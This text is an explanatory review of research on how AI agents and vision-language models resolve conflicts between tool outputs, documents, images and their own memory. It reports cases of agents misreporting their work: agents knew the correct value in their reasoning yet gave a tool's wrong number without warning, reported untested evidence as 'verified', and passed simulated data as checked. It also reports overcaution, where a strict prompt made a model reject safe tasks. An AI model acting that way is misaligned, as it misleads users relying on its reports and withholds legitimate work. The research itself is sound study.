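*DRUID* also found that documents in its real search results rarely contradicted a model's memory, and that models rejected documents less often than tests with invented passages suggest. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments in this field. It also means that an agent that searches the web may accept bad documents more often than it ignores good ones.

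### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing the next one. Researchers have looked for heads that favour the document and heads that favour the model's memory. If these heads had fixed roles, a developer could weaken one kind to make the model rely more on whichever source is more reliable.

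A head's role does not appear to be fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues describe work by Li, Chen and Tong (2025), who found that a small change in how strongly the two sources disagree can switch a head from favouring memory to favouring the document, or the reverse. The effect of adjusting several heads together is also not simply the sum of their separate effects. In their own work, Fouilhé and colleagues traced when the model comes to favour each answer, and found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the layers.

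Conflicts between facts a model has memorized also emerge in its later layers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained a model on invented biographies in which 1,000 people had two versions of one detail, such as the university they attended. They trained a second copy on only one version of each. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' confidence in an answer rose steadily until about layer 40. After that, confidence fell in the copy trained on the conflicting biographies.

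The researchers then tried to resolve these conflicts inside the model. They took the output of the attention heads in one layer of the consistent copy, inserted it into the conflicted one, and checked whether the answer changed to the consistent version. For invented biographies, this changed 59% of answers in Qwen3-4B and 62% in Llama-3.2-1B at the best single layer. For real-world facts, it changed only 27% and 42% at the best layers.

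Adjusting selected attention heads worked better than replacing a whole layer's output, but heads that specialised in one of the two competing facts were much rarer for real facts than for invented ones. Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handles every conflict. A developer who turns down one "memory head" after testing it on simple invented sentences could therefore find that the change has little effect on a real document, or the opposite effect.

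## Do agents trust their tools too much?

A tool-using agent works in a loop. The language model writes down what it plans to do next, calls a tool, reads the result, and then either makes another call or gives its final answer. Suppose the agent runs a line of code to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If the tool returns 8.809 instead, that number stays in the agent's context for every later step, and the agent may use it in further calculations.

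The agent can still run different code, warn the user, or check the number itself. Since 2.5 to the power of 7 is about 610, the answer must be only slightly above 7.

### Planted errors in three tools

Yang and colleagues, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents catch such errors. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a code executor, and a "sub-agent" (a second language model that summarises documents on request). In each case they altered only the part of the tool's output that mattered for the answer.

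For the search tests, another model rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions to include a wrong answer that fitted the surrounding text. The sub-agent tests used summaries of 45 papers and novels, and each summary contained one false claim. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, replaced the Transformer's central technique with an older one. For the code tests, the researchers set 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

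The table shows average adoption rates. The last column includes only items the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Planted error | Adopted | Adopted despite knowing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A former or easily confused answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | The answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
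| Sub-agent | A main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Result changed by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Result changed by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

With every tool, agents adopted more than a third of the plausible errors. The sub-agent results are weak evidence of overreliance, because the agents never saw the documents and could state the disputed claim correctly without help only 29% of the time. The arithmetic results are stronger evidence. On average, the models solved 85% of the problems alone. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94%, yet it gave the tool's wrong number for 60% of the problems it could solve.

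The agents caught some obvious errors. They adopted 56% of the smaller arithmetic errors when the sign was right, but only 15% when the sign was reversed. Resistance to one tool's errors did not carry over to other tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of these arithmetic errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. On a shorter search test of 90 questions, four more capable models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible errors.

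In the arithmetic tests, six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when it came from the user's message. The instructions for the tool test told the agents to solve the problem with the tool, so some of the difference may be due to agents following instructions. In the search tests, agents adopted altered results about as often when the user supplied them as when the search tool did.

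### Noticing an error and repeating it

Some agents repeated the wrong number after working out the right one. One version of Qwen3-30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, adopted the smaller planted errors in 355 runs of the arithmetic test. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and stated the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers in those 355 runs warned the user.

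Another language model labelled this reasoning, and its "conflict" label also covered complaints about rounding or formatting. The count of correct values is therefore clearer evidence. It shows that the agent often had the right answer in its context when it gave the wrong one, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the tool's number.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error included a warning. Excluding Muse, which warned users in about half of such search answers, the figure was 1.5%. Agents also tended to make more tool calls when their tools returned wrong results, especially in arithmetic. This suggests that they had noticed something, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the final answer.

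### Four attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues first tried adding one instruction to the prompt. "Compare" told the agent to check the return against its own knowledge and the task. "Verify" told it to check in a different way if it found a conflict, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the average adoption rate for plausible errors in six models, with accuracy on correct returns in brackets.

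| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

"Compare" made agents reject more errors, but also more correct search results and summaries. "Verify" did not increase rejections of correct ones. It helped only slightly in search, perhaps partly because the researchers also altered the follow-up results, so an agent that searched again found the same false answer. An independent source might have helped more. In arithmetic, agents could avoid the tool's errors by calculating without it.

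The second attempt was to label the search results. When the agents were told to consider the labels, "low reliability" reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while "high reliability" left it at 74.9%. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made little difference. When the agents weren't told to consider the labels, none of them had a clear effect on average adoption.

Third, the researchers trained the models further. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained a model to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption in all three models tested, but at best from 83.1% to 78.4%, while accuracy on correct returns fell by 1.7 points. Training on examples of successful searches made GPT-OSS-20B worse, raising its adoption rate by 12 points and lowering its accuracy on correct returns by 11. Rewarding correct answers mostly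 preserved accuracy but lowered adoption in only one model. A fourth method, in which a smaller model learned from a teacher model's output, raised adoption slightly and cut accuracy on correct returns from 93% to between 59% and 73%. The training sets had only a few hundred to about 1,200 examples, so larger ones might do better.

The fourth attempt changed the models' *activations*, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Given one correct and one corrupted arithmetic result that the models had accepted, a simple classifier could use the activations to tell which was which more than 99% of the time. The models therefore held information about the error that they did not use in their answers. The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on problems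 with corrupted results from 23% to 29%. A shift four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but it also cut accuracy on problems with correct results from 100% to 10%. In Gemma 4 31B, even the small shift lowered accuracy on problems with corrupted results, from 17% to 7%.

### When is a bad tool worse than none?

These adoption rates do not show whether the agents would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the loop, prompt and available actions the same and changing only whether the tool returned the requested evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. In the main misleading condition, each search returned a paragraph from another page.

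| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The question scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, scores were lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence. When the wrong paragraphs came from pages closely related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its score without evidence.

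Part of this drop probably comes from agents that searched without success, since an irrelevant paragraph may not suggest any particular answer. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, whereas an agent that believed the first false answer would have stopped earlier. The arithmetic test measures trust in a tool more directly, because the calculator returned a definite wrong number.

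Zhang and colleagues also tried two fixes on the question task, with 30%, 50% or 70% of returns corrupted. The first, a prompt warning agents about unreliable tools, raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The second ran each query twice and accepted the result only if the two returns shared at least half of their words; otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. This raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points but lowered Llama's by 1.7 to 4.8.

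The double query let through no corrupted returns in Qwen's runs, but it helped only a little, partly because it also discarded good evidence. If 30% of returns are corrupt, two independent returns will both be clean 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and the check accepted 51%. After a rejection, the agent has to rely on its own memory. With half of the returns corrupted, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 27 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by 3 points on the other 240. Llama could answer very few questions from memory, so it had little to gain.

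An outdated database entry would pass this check, because both queries would return it.

### Errors that nobody planted

Image-analysis tools also make many mistakes. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language agent that could call six such tools, including a text reader and an object detector. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The remaining calls did not change whether the answer was right.

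To find out how often bad output was the cause, the researchers had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the images, and it could judge 802 of them. In 309 cases the tool was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those (13.9%). This figure is rough because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the sample. It is also much lower than the rates for planted errors, probably in part because planted errors always target the answer, while natural errors are often irrelevant to the question.

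A direct contradiction had a much larger effect. When a text report correctly listed an object as present in the picture, the model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible. The probability fell to 14% with a false report that the detector had found nothing. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised it to only 46%.

The researchers concluded that it may be safer to keep a doubtful tool result out of the context than to rely on the agent to discount it. Their remedy, also called ToolGate, is a small classifier that runs before each tool call. It uses the question, the reasoning so far and the proposed call to predict whether the call will help. If the prediction is below a threshold, the call is skipped and the agent receives a message saying so. The classifier was trained on past calls, which counted as useful only if they had corrected a wrong answer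 in a run that ended in success.

On five sets of image questions, the gate cut the average number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 and the amount of text processed by a third, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5%. That version had trained on runs from the same sets of questions. A version trained on other questions saved about as much but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.2%. When the agent was asked to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made more than twice as many calls and accuracy fell to 60.0%.

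The gate gives the agent fewer chances to be misled, but it cannot detect a false return because it never receives the tool's output. A version that received only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1%, so much of the gain came from learning which tools were seldom worth calling.

### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026) found in *When the Tool Decides* that more capable models questioned their tool less. The agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could ask for a prediction from a graph neural network, a program that classifies items in a network using information about their neighbours. Agents built on the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time. The figure was 97% with 3 billion parameters and 98% with 7 billion.

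The tool also provided a score meant to show when its prediction was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model made a single call, accepted the predicted subject and never checked the score.

However, copying the tool was usually sensible. Averaged over three groups of papers, the tool was right about 48% of the time, compared with 26% for the largest model working alone. The smallest of the three models disagreed with the tool more often and was less accurate as a result. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 32% and 36%, compared with 49% for the tool.

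Wang and Vemuri measured how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring to its neural network. They compared it with an ideal selector, which chose a correct answer for each paper if any of three agents had one: the agent with the neural network, one that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, or one without tools. Among papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the selector's lead over the agent with the neural network grew from 12 percentage points with the second-largest model to 22 with the largest. Wang and Vemuri attribute this to the tool's accuracy staying fixed while the alternatives improve with the model. The comparison overstates the agent's loss, because the agent had no access to the neighbour lookup and the ideal selector knows the correct answers, which no real agent does.

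A practical selector did much worse than the ideal one. It used the neighbours' subjects when enough of them agreed and the neural network otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% in the group where neighbours mostly shared a subject, but fell in the other groups and slightly overall. The researchers estimated that a selector using four standard signals of uncertainty could recover at most about a third of the ideal selector's advantage.

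The claim that stronger models defer more does not hold well for other tools. Yang and colleagues' main results include five pairs of larger and smaller models from the same family and in the same reasoning mode. Across three tools, the larger model accepted fewer of the tools' plausible errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Most of these models are far larger than the ones Wang and Vemuri tested. One plausible explanation is that very small models disagree with a tool partly because they use it badly, and that as models get larger, they start to follow it reliably before they get better at questioning it.

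A model that can answer well alone has more to lose by following a bad tool. This explanation for the growing losses fits other tools better. In Zhang and colleagues' question test, GPT-4o had the highest score without evidence, and misleading evidence lowered its score by 50 points, compared with 18 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### A verdict on something the tool never checked

A tool can also return a correct result that is irrelevant to the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, with one version safe to complete and the other containing a reason to stop. In one task, the agent had to reconcile a person's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Two location entries were about 7 kilometres and less than 10 minutes apart, too far for someone to travel on foot in that time.

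None of the models examined in this case worked out the speed or reported a problem. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times of the records. Gemini 3 Flash reported the evidence as verified after the tool approved it, although the tool had not checked the distance. Other models suggested that the person had been travelling. That is plausible, since the distance and time imply about 42 kilometres an hour, an ordinary speed for a car, but they should have told the user that they were assuming it. A tool's approval is evidence only about what the tool tests, so an agent needs to know what the tool tests before it treats a record as verified.

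In this benchmark's tasks where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's return, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that return, so failing to look was not the usual problem. A strict instruction to check for contradictions and stop if necessary raised the share of task pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash handled both the safe and unsafe versions correctly from 40% to 63%. The same instruction made Claude Opus 4.7 too cautious. Its success on the safe versions fell from 76% to 56%, and its score on pairs fell from 59% to 51%.

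### Are tool errors too rare to matter?

Most of these experiments planted errors in every relevant tool result, and a critic could object that real tools are usually right. Trusting tools does help when they are right. The six models in the prompt tests answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without a tool and 94% with a tool that returned correct results.

Zhang and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how unreliable a tool must be before an agent is better off without it. Let e be the share of questions on which the tool misleads the agent throughout. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score with the tool is

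44.8 × (1 − e) + 4.7 × e

This falls to 22.3, the score without evidence, when e is 56%. The same calculation gives 21% for GPT-4o. A search engine that misled agents on one question in a hundred would still be well worth using, and trusting it by default would be reasonable.

Excessive caution also causes errors. On matched search questions, the "compare" instruction reduced adoption of errors by 5.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy on correct returns by 3.3 points. Even if every rejected error became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of returns were wrong. "Verify" did not measurably reduce accuracy, so it could be worthwhile at a much lower error rate, depending on the price of the extra calls.

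Isolated errors are also less harmful than the main experiments suggest. When only Qwen2.5-7B's first search returned misleading evidence and later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1, not far below its 44.8 with correct evidence throughout. An agent using an outdated database can't recover this way.

How rare errors are depends on the tool. In the sample Liu and colleagues checked for *ToolGate*, at least 309 of 802 returns (39%) were wrong, though the automatic checking was unreliable and the images were often difficult. A calculator should do far better. The objection is therefore strong for tools with a good record on the task, but weak for tools whose error rate nobody has measured. An agent should check even a reliable tool's return when it already has evidence against that return, or when acting on a wrong one would do harm it cannot undo.

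## Do models believe a picture or the text that contradicts it?

A false tool report can lead a vision-language model to answer that an object in plain view is missing. To study such conflicts, researchers pair a picture with a passage that contradicts it. In an example from Barua and colleagues, the picture shows a blue sky that the passage calls grey. The model's answer to "What colour is the sky?" shows whether it followed the image or the text.

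### Blind faith in text

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote a false description that pointed to a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table shows how often six of the models followed the false text, as a share of the answers that matched either the picture or the text.

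| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |

Deng and colleagues called this pattern "blind faith in text". The name fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy on photographs fell from 79% to 29% when it received false text, but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio of 29% for photographs looks better than it is. Its accuracy on them fell from 86% to 51%, probably because many of its answers matched neither source, and the ratio excludes those answers.

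A scam web page can imitate one company on screen while its underlying code names another, which may fool software that looks for fakes. When the researchers put misleading names in the code, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy at identifying the brand fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89%.

### Blind faith in pictures

Other models make the opposite mistake. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four models either what the picture showed or what the caption said, so every question had a right answer. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the picture when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL was mostly balanced, but on two datasets whose images are only 32 pixels wide, it often gave the caption's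 answer when asked about the picture.

The same model can also favour the text on one set of images and the picture on another. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B gave the text's answer in 84% of conflicts on a set of natural photographs, but the image's answer in 70% of conflicts on a set of controlled scenes that varied shape, colour and number.

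Telling a model which source to use doesn't always make it rely on that source. For example, a model told to use the image might correctly answer "purple" when a picture shows a purple frog and the caption calls it green. To check whether the answer depended on the image, Dassen and colleagues changed the frog to orange and asked again. They ran such tests on three small models and four datasets. In 9 of the 12 combinations, at least a quarter of the initially correct answers failed to follow the change. When they told the models to use the text and then changed the text, that share stayed below a quarter in every combination.

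A model that fails in this way may still have captured what was in the picture. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could identify both the object in the picture and the one in the caption, and could tell almost perfectly whether the two matched. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also found that models had captured the visual information even when their answers contradicted it. The models evidently had both pieces of evidence, so the next question is how they weighed them.

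### Sight against touch

Psychologists have studied the same question in people, with touch in place of text. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an experiment by Rock and Victor in which people grasped an object while looking at it through a distorting lens. They judged its size by what they saw rather than what they felt. But when Heller later blurred the view with stained glass, sight had much less influence.

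A theory that weights each source by its reliability explains both results. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the formula: the best estimate weights each sense by one divided by the variance of its errors. A Kalman filter weights a map and a sensor in the same way. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes an experiment by Ernst and Banks in which people judged width by sight and touch, and relied less on sight as the researchers added visual noise.

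People don't always reach this ideal. *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* reports that participants judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two alone, but less precisely than the formula predicts.

The formula can also be used to test AI models. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) calculates the ideal weights from how much a model's answers vary when it has only the text or only the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared six models with an ideal observer, using a picture of a ruler and a text cue. All six gave the image more weight when its ideal weight was higher. But their average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler fell furthest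 below the ideal.

### A formula for the model's choice

When a question has only two possible answers, such as blue or grey, a model cannot average them, but it can still lean towards the clearer source. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures harder by shrinking or partly hiding a coloured square, and made texts harder by replacing "blue" with a clue such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as it became more uncertain relative to the image. The models differed in their *balance point*, the difference in uncertainty at which a model followed each source equally often. The Qwen models tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

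Barua and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts individual choices. They collected 2,765 conflicts from three sets of questions about documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to severe, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. This gave 36 versions of every conflict, which they showed to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Their formula is

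joint preference = text weight × text evidence + vision weight × visual evidence + prior preference

The preferences and evidence are measured in log-odds, and positive numbers favour the text's answer over the image's.

- The *joint preference* is the model's leaning when it has the question, the passage and the image.
- The *prior preference* is its leaning when it has only the question. For example, it may favour "blue" for any sky.
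- The *text evidence* is how far the passage alone moves the model from its prior preference.
- The *visual evidence* is how far the image alone moves it, and is usually negative.
- The two *weights* show how much of each source's influence remains when the model has both. The researchers fitted them once for each model and dataset.

If both weights equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent sources.

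Qwen3.5-4B's results on real-world scenes provide an example. With clear inputs, the average text evidence was 4.77, the average visual evidence was −1.65 and the average prior preference was −0.10. The fitted weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for vision, so the formula gives

0.477 × 4.77 + 0.707 × (−1.65) − 0.10 = 1.00

Log-odds of 1.00 equal odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% preference for the text's answer. The table shows what the same weights would predict if blur or scrambled words halved the evidence from one source.

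| Case | Text's contribution | Image's contribution | Prior | Total | Preference for the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Visual evidence halved | 2.27 | −0.58 | −0.10 | 1.59 | 83% |
| Text evidence halved | 1.14 | −1.17 | −0.10 | −0.13 | 47% |

### How well does the formula fit?

The researchers fitted the weights using only cases where at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the models' preferences on new questions with both sources degraded. The table gives R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

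| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source is more decisive alone | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, but let each source change the other's influence | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

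The first rule's poor results suggest the models blend the two sources instead of picking one. The last row shows that a more complicated rule predicted no better. Gemma's lower score means the formula leaves out more of what drives Gemma's choices.

The weights also predicted preferences under other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and made passages vaguer but no less fluent. For example, a clearly visible ski brand became "partial lettering" and later just "European" skis. Predictions with the old weights were almost as accurate as those with weights fitted to the new data. The formula also worked for three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters and R-squared between 0.76 and 0.87.

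### Following the text while giving vision more weight

In the worked example, Qwen3.5-4B weighted visual evidence about one and a half times as heavily as text evidence, but it still preferred the text's answer because the text evidence was nearly three times as strong. If both weights had been 1, its preference for the text would have been 95% instead of 73%.

In every model and dataset, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as visual evidence. This is unsurprising, because the passage states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave vision more weight than text on all three datasets. Gemma3-4B followed text more often than either model, although it gave the two sources fairly similar weight. Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" comes largely from stronger text evidence, and that the weight a model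 gives each source can increase or offset this effect.

This explains why models follow false text, but it doesn't justify following it. "Evidence" in the formula means how strongly a source influences the model, and a clear false sentence can have a strong influence. An agent told that half of its captions are wrong should give less weight to even the clearest ones.

A small loss of visual evidence can also change a model's choice abruptly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the images they gave to a Qwen3 model. With the most blurred images and no text, it still answered 65% of questions correctly, down from 85%. With contradictory text, the same blurring reduced the share of answers that followed the image from 47% to 3%. A sharp switch like this can be sensible if the text is more reliable, because a model that must choose should always pick the likelier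 answer. Here the text was always wrong about the image, but the model had no information about how often the text would be wrong.

### Degrading each source in matched steps

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, tested whether models rely less on whichever source is harder to read. If they do, damaging the text and damaging the image might have similar effects. The researchers degraded one source at a time through four levels, from clean to heavily damaged, using blur and noise for images and missing or random characters for text.

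In the first test, a picture showed the words of one arithmetic problem while the text contained another. Five of the six models moved further away from damaged text than from a damaged picture. In the second test, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question. All six models reacted more strongly to damage to the chart than to damage to the report.

For example, damaging the picture of an arithmetic problem moved LLaVA-OneVision-7B towards the text by only 0.02 on the researchers' scale, while damaging the text moved it towards the picture by 1.98. In the chart test, damaging the chart moved it towards the text by 2.75, and damaging the text moved it towards the chart by 1.51. The much more capable GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also reacted more strongly to damage to the chart than to damage to the text.

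The reversal may have occurred because several models already strongly favoured the text in the arithmetic test, so the picture had little influence to lose. But it remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy when the model had only that source, and also when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. The cause is still unclear, partly because the two tests differ in several ways. By the strict definition, the arithmetic test contains no conflict, since two different problems can both have correct answers, so the chart test is the better guide to how models handle contradictions.

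### When the request misstates the picture

A user's request can also contradict the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on photographs whose objects they had already counted correctly, asking them to describe more objects than were there, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

When the picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They repeated the false number from the text in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

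Weaker visual evidence accounts for part of this. When the researchers asked only for the number of objects, the models were less confident about larger groups. Less confident models were also more likely to accept the false number, though the link was weak in one of the three models. But uncertainty about whether there are nine cats or ten is no reason to accept fifty-nine. Another cause seems to be a tendency to copy from the request. When the researchers disabled three to ten attention heads in each model, the share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the models still counted about as well as before. Disabling the same heads also made them less likely to repeat a false colour.

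The right answer is clearer for these requests than for the blue-sky test, because the user asks for a description of what is "in the image". But a model that repeats the wrong number may be deferring to the user rather than treating the text as more reliable than the image.

### Legible but wrong

Blurring an image or scrambling a passage makes it harder to read, but doesn't make its content any less true. A stale map is easy to read but no longer accurate. A model that sensibly ignores a scrambled passage could therefore still follow a clear passage that is years out of date. In Barua and colleagues' test, neither source counts as correct, so the results show which source the models prefer, not how well they judge. To test judgement, researchers would have to vary how often each source is right and give the model some way to find out.

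The exact rates may not apply to the best current models. Most models in these experiments have 2 to 12 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet relied on false text much less than small open models did. The formula is also hard to test on many commercial models because it uses the probability the model gives to each answer, which the developer may not provide.

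Barua and colleagues' main measure also compares only two answers, so it cannot detect when a model points out the contradiction. When they let the models reason before choosing between the same two answers, the choice matched the measure in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options made no difference.

All these experiments use still images, so the model cannot get a better view. As a self-driving car approaches a closed lane, its cameras usually show the cones more clearly, while its map entry stays the same. The visual evidence should therefore get stronger, and the best choice may change before the car reaches the cones.

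## Do agents notice that what they remember is out of date?

An agent that works over many steps or conversations builds up its own record of the world. It may learn that a box is empty or that a user cycles to work, and still rely on this long afterwards. If the fact changes, the agent can fail to revise its record when it receives evidence of the change, or fail to look for such evidence.

Agents often fail even when they have evidence of their mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found such evidence in the record before the failure became visible in 68 of the failed runs it examined (72%). Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Replanning seldom helped, because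 the agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

### Belief inertia in a simulated household

Wang and colleagues call this failure to revise *belief inertia*. In ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation, they collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just read. Some agents had learned from examples of successful runs and others from rewards for success.

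To measure what an agent believed, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to its task history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history, so they subtracted the result for the question alone:

belief = (yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)

Suppose "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 5 with the history, and "yes" scores 4 and "no" scores 3 without it. Subtracting the "no" score from the "yes" score gives −2 with the history and 1 without it. The belief is −2 − 1 = −3, so the agent leans towards "no". The researchers reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive number always meant a correct belief.

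They asked the question before the agent acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way. After acting, they formed a strong but wrong belief about the outcome. Reading the result moved this belief slightly towards the truth, but it stayed wrong.

A long history might have made the observation easy to miss, so the researchers cut the history to the last two turns. The inertia remained in 95% of cases. This is not an estimate of how often agents ignore observations, because the researchers selected cases in which an agent had done so. When they instead added a correct description of the scene, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents completed many more tasks. The agents could therefore make better decisions, although the description may also have helped by stating the key fact more clearly.

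Their remedy is a routine called Estimate-Verify-Update. At each step, the agent writes down what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites a short summary of the scene. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar tasks, without and with the routine.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
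| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with rewards | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Across all the tests, the agent gained an average of 10.4 points when the researchers trained it to use the routine and 3.3 points when they only described the routine in the prompt. Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. DeepSeek completed 49.8% of household tasks with the routine, but 46.3% when prompted to reflect several times instead.

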